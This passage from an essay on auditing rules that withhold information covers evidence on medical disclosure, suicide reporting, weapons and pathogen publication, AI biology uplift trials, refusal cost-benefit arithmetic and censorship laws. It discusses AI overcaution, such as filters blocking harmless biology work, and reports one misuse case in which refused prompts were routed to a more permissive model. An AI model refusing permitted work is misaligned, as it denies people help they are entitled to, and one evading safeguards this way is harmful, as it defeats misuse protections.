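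Even so, the survey was enough to discredit Clarke's strong claim. If serious study at that age commonly wrecked women's bodies, several hundred graduates should not have looked so healthy, even allowing for those missing from the survey. But the survey would have been much too weak to rule out a small harm, or a serious harm to a few.

Eleanor Sidgwick improved on the design in 1890 by comparing former women students of Cambridge and Oxford with their sisters, who had much the same upbringing. The students were slightly healthier. Some families may have sent the stronger daughter to university, which would explain the difference, but it would be hard to argue from these figures that studying had made the students ill.

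### A randomised trial of bad news

Researchers can address that last doubt by randomly assigning who gets the knowledge. The REVEAL study did this with healthy people's genetic risk of Alzheimer's disease. The ε4 variant of the APOE gene raises that risk without making the disease certain. When the study began, doctors had no way to prevent Alzheimer's, and many thought that telling people their genotype would cause distress for no benefit.

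In *Disclosure of APOE Genotype for Risk of Alzheimer's Disease* (2009), Robert Green and colleagues randomly assigned 162 healthy adults, each with a parent who had Alzheimer's, either to learn their genotype or not, and gave both groups counselling. Over the following year they measured mood with standard questionnaires. Average scores showed no statistically significant difference between those who learned their genotype and those who did not. The scores were, respectively, 4.5 and 4.4 for anxiety, 8.8 and 8.7 for depression, and 6.9 and 7.5 for distress about the test.

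An average like this can hide people who were hurt, because the relief of those with good news may cancel out the distress of those with bad news. Green and colleagues therefore compared people who learned that they carried ε4 with the whole group that was not told their results, and again found no significant difference. Carriers were more distressed about the test than people who learned that they did not carry ε4, but an auditor wants to know whether bad news causes more distress than no news, which is what the first comparison tests.

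*Psychological, behavioral and social effects of disclosing Alzheimer's disease biomarkers* describes a smaller study in which Romero and colleagues told 76 people their genotype and asked how they felt. After one month, 8 of the 27 carriers said they felt depressed, and after ten months 4 still did. No non-carrier reported feeling depressed at either point, and most said they were relieved. The study had no comparison group of people who weren't told their genotype, so we can't tell how many of those carriers would have felt depressed anyway.

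REVEAL's reassuring result also applies only to people like its participants. They were mostly well-educated women, and the researchers excluded anyone with clinically significant anxiety or depression, according to *Disclosure of Genetic Risk Factors for Alzheimer's Disease to Cognitively Healthy Individuals*. This protected vulnerable volunteers, but it also excluded the people therapeutic privilege is meant to protect. The trial was also too small to rule out rare but serious harm. If 100 people hear some news and none is seriously harmed, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3 in 100.

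The same review describes a harm that mood questionnaires would miss. In other studies, disclosure worsened people's opinion of their own memory and their scores on objective memory tests. Perhaps carriers who expect to forget things try less hard or lose confidence. Carriers who knew their status were more likely to plan to buy long-term care insurance, a sensible use of the information.

### Test results without the doctor

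Medical records provided a much larger test. In the OpenNotes study of 2012, more than a hundred primary care doctors at three American sites let patients read their visit notes online. Of the 5,391 patients who read at least one note and answered a survey, between 1% and 8%, depending on the site, said the notes had caused confusion, worry or offence. Nearly all the respondents wanted to keep reading their notes.

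Test results seemed riskier to release than notes, and hospitals used to delay those that might frighten people, such as HIV tests, biopsies and genetic tests for Huntington's disease, so that a doctor could explain them first. A federal rule ended most of these delays in April 2021. *Perspectives of Patients About Immediate Access to Test Results* (Steitz, Turer and colleagues, 2023) reports a later survey of 8,139 patients and carers at four academic medical centres. Of those who answered the question, 95.7% wanted results as soon as they were ready, even before a doctor had seen them. Among people whose latest results were abnormal, the figure was 95.3%.

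Of the patients whose results were not normal, 16.5% felt more worried after looking at them, compared with 5.0% of those with normal results. But an abnormal result is worrying however it arrives, and Steitz and colleagues did not compare these patients with others who heard the same kind of news later from a doctor. Fewer than a fifth of the people they contacted replied, and all who did were already using the online system, so people who disliked it may be missing from the sample.

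The newest large study is also a survey. In *Patient Anxiety About Immediately Released Laboratory Test Results*, Suresh, Steitz and colleagues (2026) questioned 13,898 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center soon after an appointment and checked hospital records to confirm that they had opened their results. While waiting for their results, 28% had felt at least somewhat anxious. After seeing them, 4.6% felt more anxious than before, and most of the rest felt better or the same.

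Suresh and colleagues also examined who was in that 4.6%. Patients who were already anxious had higher odds of feeling worse, and having a test that could diagnose cancer raised the odds about one and a half times. People over eighty had much lower odds than people under thirty-five. Of all the patients, 89% had taken at least one test on the hospital's own list of "sensitive" tests, but taking a listed test did not predict more anxiety. Delaying the results of every test on the list would have made nearly everyone wait to spare a small group whom the list did not identify. Even among patients who felt worse, about four in five planned to look at their next results straight away.

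A few patients were clearly harmed. *Direct Release of Test Results to Patients Increases Patient Engagement* describes one who opened an abnormal Pap test result on a Friday evening and believed she had cancer until her doctor could reassure her on Monday. A hospital could have prevented this by sending an explanation with the result or by letting patients choose to wait. Doctors often predict such distress. *Patient and Health Care Provider Perspectives on Patient Access to Test Results* examined four studies of doctors' concerns, in which the doctors did not specify whether patients had told them about the distress or they had assumed it.

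### The argument for withholding, premise by premise

The case for keeping someone ignorant for their own good, and not to protect third parties, has four premises.

1. This person will be worse off, all things considered, for knowing.
2. The person withholding the knowledge can tell this in advance, and more reliably than the person concerned.
3. No gentler method, such as offering support or asking first, would avoid most of the harm.
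4. The harm avoided is serious enough to outweigh the wrong of making the decision for someone else.

The first premise compares knowledge with ignorance, so an auditor also has to measure the harm ignorance does. *Prognostic Disclosure to Patients with Cancer Near the End of Life* discusses a study in which terminal cancer patients who were too optimistic about their prognosis often asked for treatment that most doctors would consider futile. Miklos Arato's doctors never told him the statistics for his disease, pancreatic cancer. After he died, his family sued, arguing that he would have refused a gruelling treatment and put his business in order if he had known. The California Supreme Court ruled for the doctors in 1993, but the losses the family described are real. Information can also help patients directly. The President's Commission cites studies in which patients who were told what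 to expect from surgery had less anxiety afterwards, needed fewer painkillers and left hospital sooner.

The evidence for the second premise is weak. Within a generation, doctors almost completely reversed their policy on telling patients they had cancer, and they claimed the same kind of knowledge both times. Vanderbilt's list of sensitive tests did little to identify which patients would feel worse. The best defence of the premise is that some patients misunderstand what they are told. *On Telling Patients the Truth*, a 1979 defence of withholding by Lipkin, a physician, argues that patients often have mistaken ideas of how the body works and hear selectively when they are frightened, so accurate communication may be impossible. That is probably true of many conversations, but a doctor who gives up on explaining leaves the patient with the mistaken ideas.

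Asking patients first often defeats the third premise. *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy* (1995), a survey of 800 older Americans, found that Korean American and Mexican American respondents were more likely than others to want their family to handle medical decisions. Forcing a prognosis on a patient who wants this ignores their wishes, as does hiding one from a patient who wants to know. The paper recommended asking each patient, which leaves the decision with them even if they choose not to hear.

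Most of the philosophical disagreement concerns the fourth premise. Defenders of autonomy reply that adults are entitled to run their own lives on the facts, including painful ones, and that a doctor who conceals a fatal illness takes away the patient's last chance to decide how to spend the time left. On this view, proof that the truth causes some distress would not justify withholding it. The reply is weakest when the news itself would destroy the patient's ability to choose, as it might in a suicidal crisis, and the President's Commission drew its line roughly there.

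Two philosophers have defended a related practice called epistemic paternalism, which means withholding information, or otherwise interfering with how people inquire, to make their beliefs more accurate. Alvin Goldman introduced the term in *Epistemic Paternalism* (1991). His main example is the courtroom, where a judge may keep a defendant's criminal record from the jury because jurors would give it too much weight. Goldman uses the example to argue against the principle that anyone who controls the evidence should pass on everything relevant if doing so is no burden. He thinks the right choice depends on, among other things, how expert the controller is, how the audience will use the information and whether they have other sources.

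Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij went further in *Epistemic Paternalism: A Defence* (2013). He argues that people reason with predictable biases and, because they are overconfident, will not volunteer for the methods that would correct those biases. He concludes that others may sometimes impose such methods without consulting them. There must be good evidence that the interference is very likely to leave the people affected better informed, and the reasons for it must fit with other reasons, including moral ones. He denies that respect for autonomy rules out all interference of this kind.

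Neither defence justifies a doctor hiding a cancer diagnosis, because the patient is left with a false belief about something as important as having cancer. At most, such a defence could justify a short delay while someone prepares an explanation, if patients who waited turned out to understand their results better. Goldman's jurors also differ from patients because they are deciding another person's fate. The judge withholds evidence partly to protect the defendant, and the rules for doing so are public. A patient deciding about their own body has a much stronger claim to see the whole file.

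### Health answers from AI assistants

When an assistant answers a question about a scan or a drug dose with little more than advice to see a doctor, the company behind it is relying on Holmes's prediction or on Lipkin's claim that people will misunderstand. The company could test either one by randomly giving some users a full answer and others the cautious one, then comparing how well each group understood their situation, how anxious they were and whether they got the care they needed. It could report results separately for users who were already anxious before they asked.

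The closest study to such a trial gave people access to assistants but did not vary how much the assistants disclosed. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. The study randomly assigned them to use one of three language models or whatever source they would normally use. The models alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 35%, no better than the control group. Users often left out important details or did not adopt a correct suggestion.

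This somewhat supports the worry about misunderstanding, at least for models from 2024. The trial did not test whether vaguer answers would have served those people better, because nobody was assigned to receive them. If a company withholds health information to protect users but has not made that comparison, an auditor should record the harm as predicted but untested, and ask what happened to users of other assistants that gave the answer.

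## When knowledge is dangerous: suicide reports, weapons and pathogens

Some knowledge does get people killed, so an auditor who treats every safety claim as an excuse will sometimes be wrong. Newspaper reports of suicides are probably the best-documented case, because researchers could count the deaths before and after newspapers changed what they printed.

### Suicide reports in Vienna

From 1984, suicides on Vienna's subway rose sharply, and newspapers often reported them sensationally. In mid-1987 the Austrian Association for Suicide Prevention wrote guidelines for journalists and took them to editors. It asked reporters to leave out details of how the person died, avoid presenting the death as romantic or inevitable, keep the story off the front page and write about ways out of a crisis. The guidelines had no legal force, so nobody had to decide whether the state could have imposed them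 under Scanlon's principle.

Suicides and attempts on the subway fell from 19 in the first half of 1987 to 3 in the second, according to the review *Strategies for Reducing Suicide at Railroads*. Suicides then stayed about 75% lower for five years.

The guidelines limited detail and tone, but an editor who followed them could still report that someone had died. The association went further in its talks with editors, which the review says aimed to "cease or minimize" reporting on suicide. A later statistical analysis, cited in *Suicide epidemics*, attributed the fall to changes in both the quality and the quantity of coverage. An auditor therefore can't tell from Vienna's numbers how much of the fall came from better articles and how much from fewer articles.

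Something other than press coverage might also explain the fall. An unusually bad half-year is often followed by a better one by chance, though chance alone would hardly keep the numbers low for five years. The subway had more stations during the years of heavy coverage, a factor raised in *The socio-environmental determinants of railway suicide*, and that may explain part of the rise. It can't explain the fall, because the network kept growing. The evaluators also found no significant link between clusters of suicides and media reports, which counts against the theory that readers were imitating what they read. *Interventions to reduce suicides at suicide hotspots* found no other site where anyone had tested such guidelines.

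The best evidence that newspaper coverage affected suicides comes from the rest of Austria. In 2007 Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and Gernot Sonneck estimated that there were about 81 fewer suicides a year nationwide after the guidelines, with the strongest effect where the cooperating newspapers had the most readers. A general improvement in mental health would not explain this regional pattern.

A 2020 meta-analysis by Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues, *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide*, pooled studies from several countries. Suicides rose by 13% in the weeks after the media reported a celebrity's suicide, and suicides by a particular method rose by 30% when the reports named that method. General reporting of suicide had no measurable effect, but only five studies examined it, and they typically followed deaths for just a day. The harm seems to come mainly from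 reports that involve celebrities or give details. Current recommendations to journalists fit these findings fairly well. *A Longitudinal Dynamic Perspective on Quality in Journalism* sorts them into limits on method, location, prominence and anything that encourages readers to identify with the person who died.

An AI assistant could likewise discuss suicide, grief or a death in the news and point to help, while leaving out methods. This evidence would not support refusing to discuss the subject at all.

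### The hydrogen bomb article

Suicides are common enough that researchers can count them to test whether news reports of suicide lead to more deaths. Nobody can run a similar test of whether publishing weapons information makes nuclear war more likely, so judges and officials have had to rely on argument to assess that danger.

In early 1979 *The Progressive*, a monthly magazine in Wisconsin, was about to print the journalist Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews, without access to secret documents. He did so partly to show that official secrecy mostly kept citizens out of the debate about nuclear weapons. The government asked a court to block publication, arguing that under the Atomic Energy Act, information about weapon design is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen.

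In *United States v. The Progressive*, Judge Robert Warren blocked publication of the article in March. He accepted that it was not a do-it-yourself guide, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country build a bomb faster. He reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would damage the freedom of the press, while wrongly allowing publication "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

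The government's case weakened over the next six months. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a report with similar information on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the government's weapons laboratory. Officials said they had declassified it by mistake. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, that contained much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. *The Progressive* ran Morland's article in its November issue.

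No evidence has emerged that the article helped any country build a bomb. That doesn't prove there was no risk, since a small chance of catastrophe usually passes without one. But Warren compared the worst possible result of publishing with the ordinary harm of silence, and gave too little weight to how likely that result was or how much Morland added to what a foreign weapons programme could already find. A judge who reasoned this way would have to ban almost anything about nuclear weapons. Officials probably did believe in the danger, but they also had a classification system to defend. By suing, they created what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, because they told foreign readers that Morland had got the design roughly right.

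### The bird flu papers

The bird flu virus H5N1 has killed about half the people with confirmed infections, but it does not spread easily from person to person. In 2011 two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made altered forms that could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. The teams wanted to know whether the virus could start a pandemic and which changes to watch for in nature. They submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

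That December, the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the government on research that could be misused, recommended that the journals print the general findings but leave out the methods and the exact genetic changes. In March 2012 the board met again, read revised versions of both papers, and voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's.

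The revised papers had made the danger look smaller. Fouchier explained that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died of it, although many people had assumed they had. The board now judged that the details would not let anyone do immediate harm, and it had heard evidence that they could help health officials recognise dangerous strains in birds. Its original compromise had also failed, because nobody had found a legal and practical way to give the missing details only to the scientists who needed them. This meant that a ban on publishing would also keep the details from people tracking the virus, although it did not make the information any safer.

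Six members still opposed publishing Fouchier's paper after seeing the same evidence, so the judgement was close. Michael Osterholm, a board member, complained that the organisers had arranged the meeting to produce the result they got. The National Institutes of Health had helped pay for both studies and managed the board, so it had an interest in seeing the work published. An auditor should check who gains from openness as well as from secrecy.

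### How much AI helps a novice in the laboratory

AI companies restrict answers about biology largely because someone might use them to make a pathogen. By early 2025 they had some reason to worry. OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. But an auditor needs to know the marginal uplift, meaning the help a source gives a would-be wrongdoer beyond what they could get elsewhere, and a test score does not measure that.

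*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test of this in a real laboratory. The researchers gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned about half of the participants to use the internet alone and the rest to use the internet plus the leading AI models of mid-2025, with safety classifiers switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

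This result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the 77 forecasters and subject experts surveyed had expected about 27% of the AI group and 12% of the others to finish. So few people finished in either group that, if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

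Other results weakly suggested that AI helped. In the cell culture task, 69% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55% of the others, just short of statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned.

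In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined the participants' chats and notebooks and found that the models had often given bad advice for one task. Only 29 of the 77 people in the AI group started lab work with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 succeeded. The trial's result, which many people read as proof that the need for hands-on skill protects us, was therefore partly due to bad advice. The 29 may have been the abler participants, so better advice might not have helped the rest as much. But models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, and a repeat of the trial could well find more uplift. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that inexperience is a poor defence in any case, because the simplest misuse requires only basic laboratory skills.

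Studies of work done at a desk disagree with one another.

- In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI got over 17% of computer-based biology tasks right, compared with about 5% for novices with the internet alone. On one set of long-form virology questions, AI made no clear difference.
- Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a study led from Amazon, had non-experts write attack plans for specialists to grade. They confirmed material uplift for radiological weapons but not for biological, chemical or nuclear ones.
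- Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the company's new model with Kimi K3, an existing one. This is a good way to measure what a release adds to what people already have, but the trial was small and its result was not statistically significant.

The big laboratory trial tested only novices, so it provides little evidence about trained scientists. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), AI is more likely to give scientists speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting than entirely new skills.

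### Risk classifications and Anthropic's cases

Companies have to decide what to restrict before this evidence is complete. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) summarises how three companies had classified their models by mid-2026.

| Developer and model | The developer's own classification of biological risk |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 | Could plausibly help people with basic technical training to pursue known weapons; below the threshold for helping experts to create new ones |
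| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | "High" capability in biology and chemistry |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro | Below the critical level, but at the alert threshold |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Below the critical level |

Each company sets its own scale, so an auditor can't use these labels to rank the models. The scales also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. Outside assessments help a little. In December, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) described OpenAI's newest flagship model as highly capable in biology, but not distinctly more capable than earlier models.

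The evidence above concerns what the models can do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) provides rare evidence about who is using them. It describes a search of 30 days of activity linked to what the company calls adversarial state institutions, which found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential, meaning the same work could serve medicine or weapons.

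The company also described five cases in detail, including two that involved making dangerous viruses more transmissible or better adapted to mammals. It withheld the names of the scientists and their institutions and said it did not claim they intended harm. It did not treat the cases as evidence of an imminent threat. Many of the users had hidden their locations, which looks suspicious, but an honest vaccine researcher in their countries would have had to do the same because Anthropic does not offer its service there.

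Two of the cases suggest that some refusals prevent more than others. In one, Anthropic's filters confined a researcher to its weakest models, and the company judged that the help he or she got was mainly clerical. In the other, the operators of an online platform sent a competitor's more permissive model the prompts that Claude would refuse, so refusing may have prevented very little.

Outsiders can't check these accounts, which support Anthropic's case for limiting its strongest biology models to vetted users. But Anthropic also reported that most of the activity it found was ordinary science, which a company inventing a pretext would be unlikely to volunteer.

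### Weighing the harm against the loss

An auditor can put these considerations into one comparison. Refusing a type of question is worthwhile if

**N × p × u × S > N × (1 − p) × v**

where

- N is the number of people who ask,
- p is the share of them who intend harm,
- u is the marginal uplift, here the amount by which an answer raises a harmful asker's chance of success,
- S is the severity, or the damage that one success would do,
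- v is the value that each of the other askers loses through a refusal.

The left side is the expected harm from answering, and the right side is what everyone else loses if the assistant refuses. As an invented example, suppose a million people a year ask a certain kind of question, one in 100,000 of them means harm, and an answer is worth $5 to each of the rest. Ten of the askers then mean harm, and refusing everyone costs the others about $5 million a year.

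| Invented case | Uplift (u) | Severity (S) | Expected harm from answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A crime that does limited damage | 1 in 10,000 | $10 million | $10,000 | Answer |
| A large epidemic | 1 in 10,000 | $100 billion | $100 million | Refuse |
| The same epidemic, but the answer is in most textbooks | 1 in 1,000,000 | $100 billion | $1 million | Answer |

The first two cases differ only in severity, which is enough to reverse the decision. The third is as severe as the second, but the asker could get nearly the same help from a library. That kind of availability is why the documents at Los Alamos did so much damage to the government's case against *The Progressive*.

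N cancels out because it multiplies both sides, so more askers make both sides larger without changing which is greater. When p is tiny, the test becomes whether u × S is greater than v ÷ p, which is $500,000 with these numbers. An auditor can use this shorter test to ask a company what it would have to believe to justify its rule.

The formula takes the severity as given, so a slaveholder could have counted the loss of his slaves under S, and only a moral judgement would exclude it. It also treats v as a private loss. If refusals slow down work on vaccines, some of the loss falls on people who never asked anything, and some of it is a loss of safety, which the bird flu board had to consider.

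### Uncertainty as a reason and as an excuse

Nobody knows the value of u for a serious pathogen, and p is hardly better known. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom said that AI already meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. The survey shows that many experts are worried, but it doesn't provide a value for u or p.

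Ignorance of this kind can be a good reason for caution. In the invented epidemic example, suppose a company thinks there is a 90% chance that the uplift is one in a million and a 10% chance that it is one in 10,000. The expected harm is 0.9 × $1 million plus 0.1 × $100 million, or $10.9 million. That is more than the $5 million lost by refusing, so the company should refuse even though it believes its answers are probably almost harmless. Another reason to wait for better evidence is that the company can lift a refusal next month but can't undo an epidemic.

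The same arithmetic can justify nearly any refusal. If a company can choose the severity and nobody can measure the uplift, it can always assume a catastrophe large enough to outweigh the loss from withholding knowledge. It could use this argument to refuse help with school biology homework, or to protect itself from bad press and call that precaution. Nobody can tell from the calculation alone whether a company is sincere, because a sincere company and an insincere one would use the same figures.

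The company's response to its uncertainty is more informative. A company that is really unsure has reason to pay for trials, say what result would make it relax the rule, and relax it if that result arrives. After seeing new data, the bird flu board reversed itself in little more than three months.

Anthropic's record with Claude Fable 5 is partly reassuring on this point. When the company released the model in June 2026, it warned in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. In August it cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce such errors, but still barred work in areas such as virology and toxicology, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The cut suggests that the first version had stopped a great deal of harmless work,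 and paying customers wanted the change. The restrictions on virology and toxicology are a harder test, because the company has not yet had to show what evidence would persuade it to lift them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), from November, still describes strong biology safeguards on the public model.

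## Does the rule match the stated harm? Censorship laws that spread

A rule can address a real danger and still block the wrong things. Pathogens are dangerous, but Claude Fable 5's first biology filters also stopped a lot of harmless work. Once an auditor has established that a harm is real, the next step is to list what the rule blocks, compare that with what the stated reason covers, and note anything that appears in only one of the two. The auditor also needs to record dates, because a rule that fits its reason at first may fit it badly ten years later.

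Supporters of the US Comstock Act of 1873 and of Russia's internet blacklist of 2012 argued that these measures would protect children. Both also kept a great deal from adults.

### The Comstock Act and birth control

Anthony Comstock, a dry-goods salesman in New York, began reporting sellers of erotic books to the police around 1870, and the Young Men's Christian Association soon backed him. He warned that dealers were mailing pornography to boarding-school pupils. Congress had already banned obscene publications from the mail, but Comstock wanted a stronger law, and in March 1873 Congress passed one with hardly any debate. It covered obscene books and pictures, but also anything meant to prevent conception or cause an abortion, and written information about where or how to get such things. Offenders faced up to ten years of hard labour. The Post Office made Comstock a special agent to enforce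 the law.

Comstock saw pornography and contraception as one problem. Some dealers sold both, and he believed that fear of pregnancy kept young people chaste, so contraceptives could corrupt them just as pornography could. Even if he was right about the young, his reason did not extend to a married woman of forty whose doctor had warned her that another birth might kill her. The act still applied to her. An early draft had exempted articles prescribed by a physician in good standing, but the Senate removed the exemption.

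Judges extended the law further by borrowing an English test that asked whether a text tended to deprave people whose minds were open to immoral influences. In practice, they judged a text by its most impressionable reader, so adults could receive by post only what was fit for a child. In 1876 a federal court in New York convicted the physician Edward Bliss Foote of mailing contraceptive advice.

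Margaret Sanger, a nurse and birth control campaigner, first came into conflict with the act in 1913, when the Post Office objected to her newspaper column on venereal disease. The next year prosecutors charged her over her magazine *The Woman Rebel*, which argued for contraception but did not explain how to practise it. She left for Europe before the trial, and the government dropped the case in 1916. Scanlon distinguishes between giving people reasons to do something and giving them the means to do it, and prosecutors were now using the act against someone who had given reasons.

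Mary Ware Dennett's case shows the mismatch best, because officials used a law meant to protect the young to suppress a pamphlet written for them. In 1915 Dennett wrote an essay about sex for her two sons because she could not find an honest book to give them, and she later sold it as a pamphlet, *The Sex Side of Life*. Churches bought copies, as did branches of the YMCA, which had once sponsored Comstock. The Post Office banned the pamphlet in 1922, while Dennett was lobbying Congress to remove contraception from the act, but she kept mailing it. In 1929, after a postal inspector had ordered a copy under a false name, a jury convicted her and the judge fined her $300. An appeals court reversed the conviction in 1930, ruling that serious and accurate sex education is not obscene.

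The ban on contraceptives lasted longer. In 1932 customs officers seized a parcel of 120 pessaries that a Japanese doctor had sent to Hannah Stone, a physician at Sanger's clinic in New York. The seizure led to *United States v. One Package*, decided in 1936 under a tariff law descended from the Comstock Act. The appeals court noted that the law banned only articles for "unlawful" abortion, which let doctors end a dangerous pregnancy, but that its literal wording did not let them prevent one. The judges thought Congress could not have intended this inconsistency, and held that the ban did not cover articles that competent doctors would use to protect their patients. One of them, Learned Hand, agreed with the result but suspected that Congress had meant the ban literally in 1873.

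Congress removed most of the act's language about contraception in 1971, ninety-eight years after adding it, but left the language about abortion.

### The act's present status

The act therefore still bans from the mail every article "designed, adapted, or intended for producing abortion", as well as information on how to get one. Congress extended a companion section to the internet in 1996. But *Anti-abortion groups urge attorney general to halt mailing of abortion pills* (Moseley-Morris, 2026) calls the act a "zombie law" that the government has not enforced for decades.

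Whether the Comstock Act could be enforced again depends largely on how officials read it. After the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, the US Postal Service asked the Justice Department whether it could still carry abortion pills. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the Comstock Act to the Mailing of Prescription Drugs* (2022) concluded that mailing them is legal unless the sender intends the recipient to use them unlawfully. It relied on decades of court rulings that had narrowed the act in this way and argued that Congress had accepted those rulings. A memorandum from the conservative Heritage Foundation (2023) objected that the department had in effect written a new statute.

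The dispute reached the Supreme Court in 2026. Louisiana had sued the Food and Drug Administration for letting patients get the abortion pill mifepristone without seeing a provider in person, and argued among other things that mailing the pill broke the Comstock Act, according to JURIST's *Supreme Court preserves telehealth access to abortion pill mifepristone pending appeal* (2026). An appeals court suspended the agency's rule on 1 May, and on 14 May the Supreme Court, in *Danco Laboratories, LLC v. Louisiana* (2026), put that suspension on hold while the appeal continues. Justice Clarence Thomas dissented and called the manufacturers' business a "criminal enterprise" under the act. Dorf's *The Mifepristone Dissents by Justices Thomas and Alito Are a Hot Mess* (2026) notes that no other justice joined him on that point, but that others might in a later case. By August the head of the Justice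 Department, Todd Blanche, had pledged to review the 2022 opinion, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anti-abortion groups applaud Blanche review of Biden DOJ policy* (2026). In September the appeals court judges seemed to doubt that Louisiana was entitled to sue, Law360's *5th Circ. Appears Skeptical Of La. Abortion Pill Suit* reported.

The reasons offered for the act have also changed. Comstock wanted to protect morals, while McDonnell (2024), a lawyer who supports the abortion provisions, defends them partly for their benefits to health and safety. Some of today's supporters sincerely believe in those benefits, and a new reason for an old rule can be a good one. But an auditor should test the new reason from the beginning, because the evidence and debate behind the original rule concerned something else. An AI company might similarly introduce a filter to satisfy an app store and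 later describe it as a safety measure.

### Russia's internet blacklist

When Russia set up its register of banned websites in 2012, officials claimed they would use it mainly against child pornography, drug use and material promoting suicide, according to the digital-rights group EFF. Internet providers had to block whatever was on the list. The aims were reasonable and some of the material was plainly harmful, but even then the rule matched those aims poorly. Regulators classed a make-up tutorial for faking a cut as information about suicide. Google challenged that decision in court in early 2013 and lost.

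Later laws widened the grounds for blocking, and eventually reached people who only went looking for the material.

| In force | What the authorities could newly block or punish | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | Child pornography, and information on drugs and suicide methods | Protecting children |
| August 2013 | Pirated films and television | Copyright |
| February 2014 | "Extremist" material and calls to riot or to join unauthorised protests, without a court order | Public order |
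| May 2015 | Pirated books, music and software | Copyright |
| March 2019 | "Fake news", and insults to the state | Public safety, respect for the state |
| December 2022 | "Propaganda" for same-sex relationships, to any audience | Traditional values |
| September 2025 | Deliberately searching for listed extremist material (a fine for the reader) | Extremism |

The authorities used the February 2014 law at least twenty times in its first month, according to East-West Digital News' *Russian authorities tighten screws on online media*. On 13 March, as Russia was taking over Crimea, the prosecutor general's office asked for blocks on the opposition news sites Grani.ru, Kasparov.ru and EJ.ru, according to Global Voices' *Russia Blocks Four Opposition Media Portals* (2014). The regulator, Roskomnadzor, cited "calls for participation in unauthorized rallies". It also had the opposition politician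 Alexei Navalny's blog blocked, but on the ground that it broke the terms of his house arrest, according to The Moscow Times' *Access Blocked to Major Opposition Sites and Navalny's Blog* (2014).

Russia came to block protest calls with the system it had built to protect children. The Russian journalist Andrei Soldatov counted four official blacklists in 2014, covering extremism; child pornography, drugs and suicide; copyright; and protest calls. Parliament debated a separate law for most of these, each with its own reason, so a defender of the system could fairly say that the child-protection list never spread in the legal text. But the same regulator ran the blocking and the same internet providers carried it out. The regulator, Roskomnadzor, announced that the three news sites had joined "the unified register of banned content", according to Reporters Without Borders' *How far will the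 crackdown on dissent go?* (2014). In 2012 the government had needed a frightening reason to make every provider install a means of blocking websites. By 2014 the equipment and procedures were in place, and adding protest calls took little more than a new legal category.

AI companies are in a similar position once they have a classifier that screens every request. Training it to recognise one more topic takes much less work than building it did, so an auditor should treat introducing the classifier and adding each later topic as separate decisions.

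### Bayev v. Russia

Russian legislators also used child protection to justify banning "propaganda" for homosexuality among minors, first in regions such as Ryazan in 2006 and then federally in 2013. The ban was not part of the blacklist at that stage, but the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Bayev and Others v. Russia* (2017) is a good model of how to compare a rule with its stated reason.

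Three gay rights activists had stood with banners outside a secondary school, a children's library and the St Petersburg city administration. One banner read "Homosexuality is normal". Local courts fined them the equivalent of €34 to €180 each. The Russian government defended the law by saying it protected morals, health and population growth, and children, whom it thought activists might recruit into a homosexual way of life.

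The European court accepted that protecting minors was the main reason for the laws, and then looked for the match.

- Reach. One activist paid a fine for a protest outside a government building, which is not a place for children. It seemed that a passing child's glance would be enough to make a banner illegal anywhere. Russia's Constitutional Court had exempted neutral information, but judges had found even "Homosexuality is natural" insufficiently neutral.
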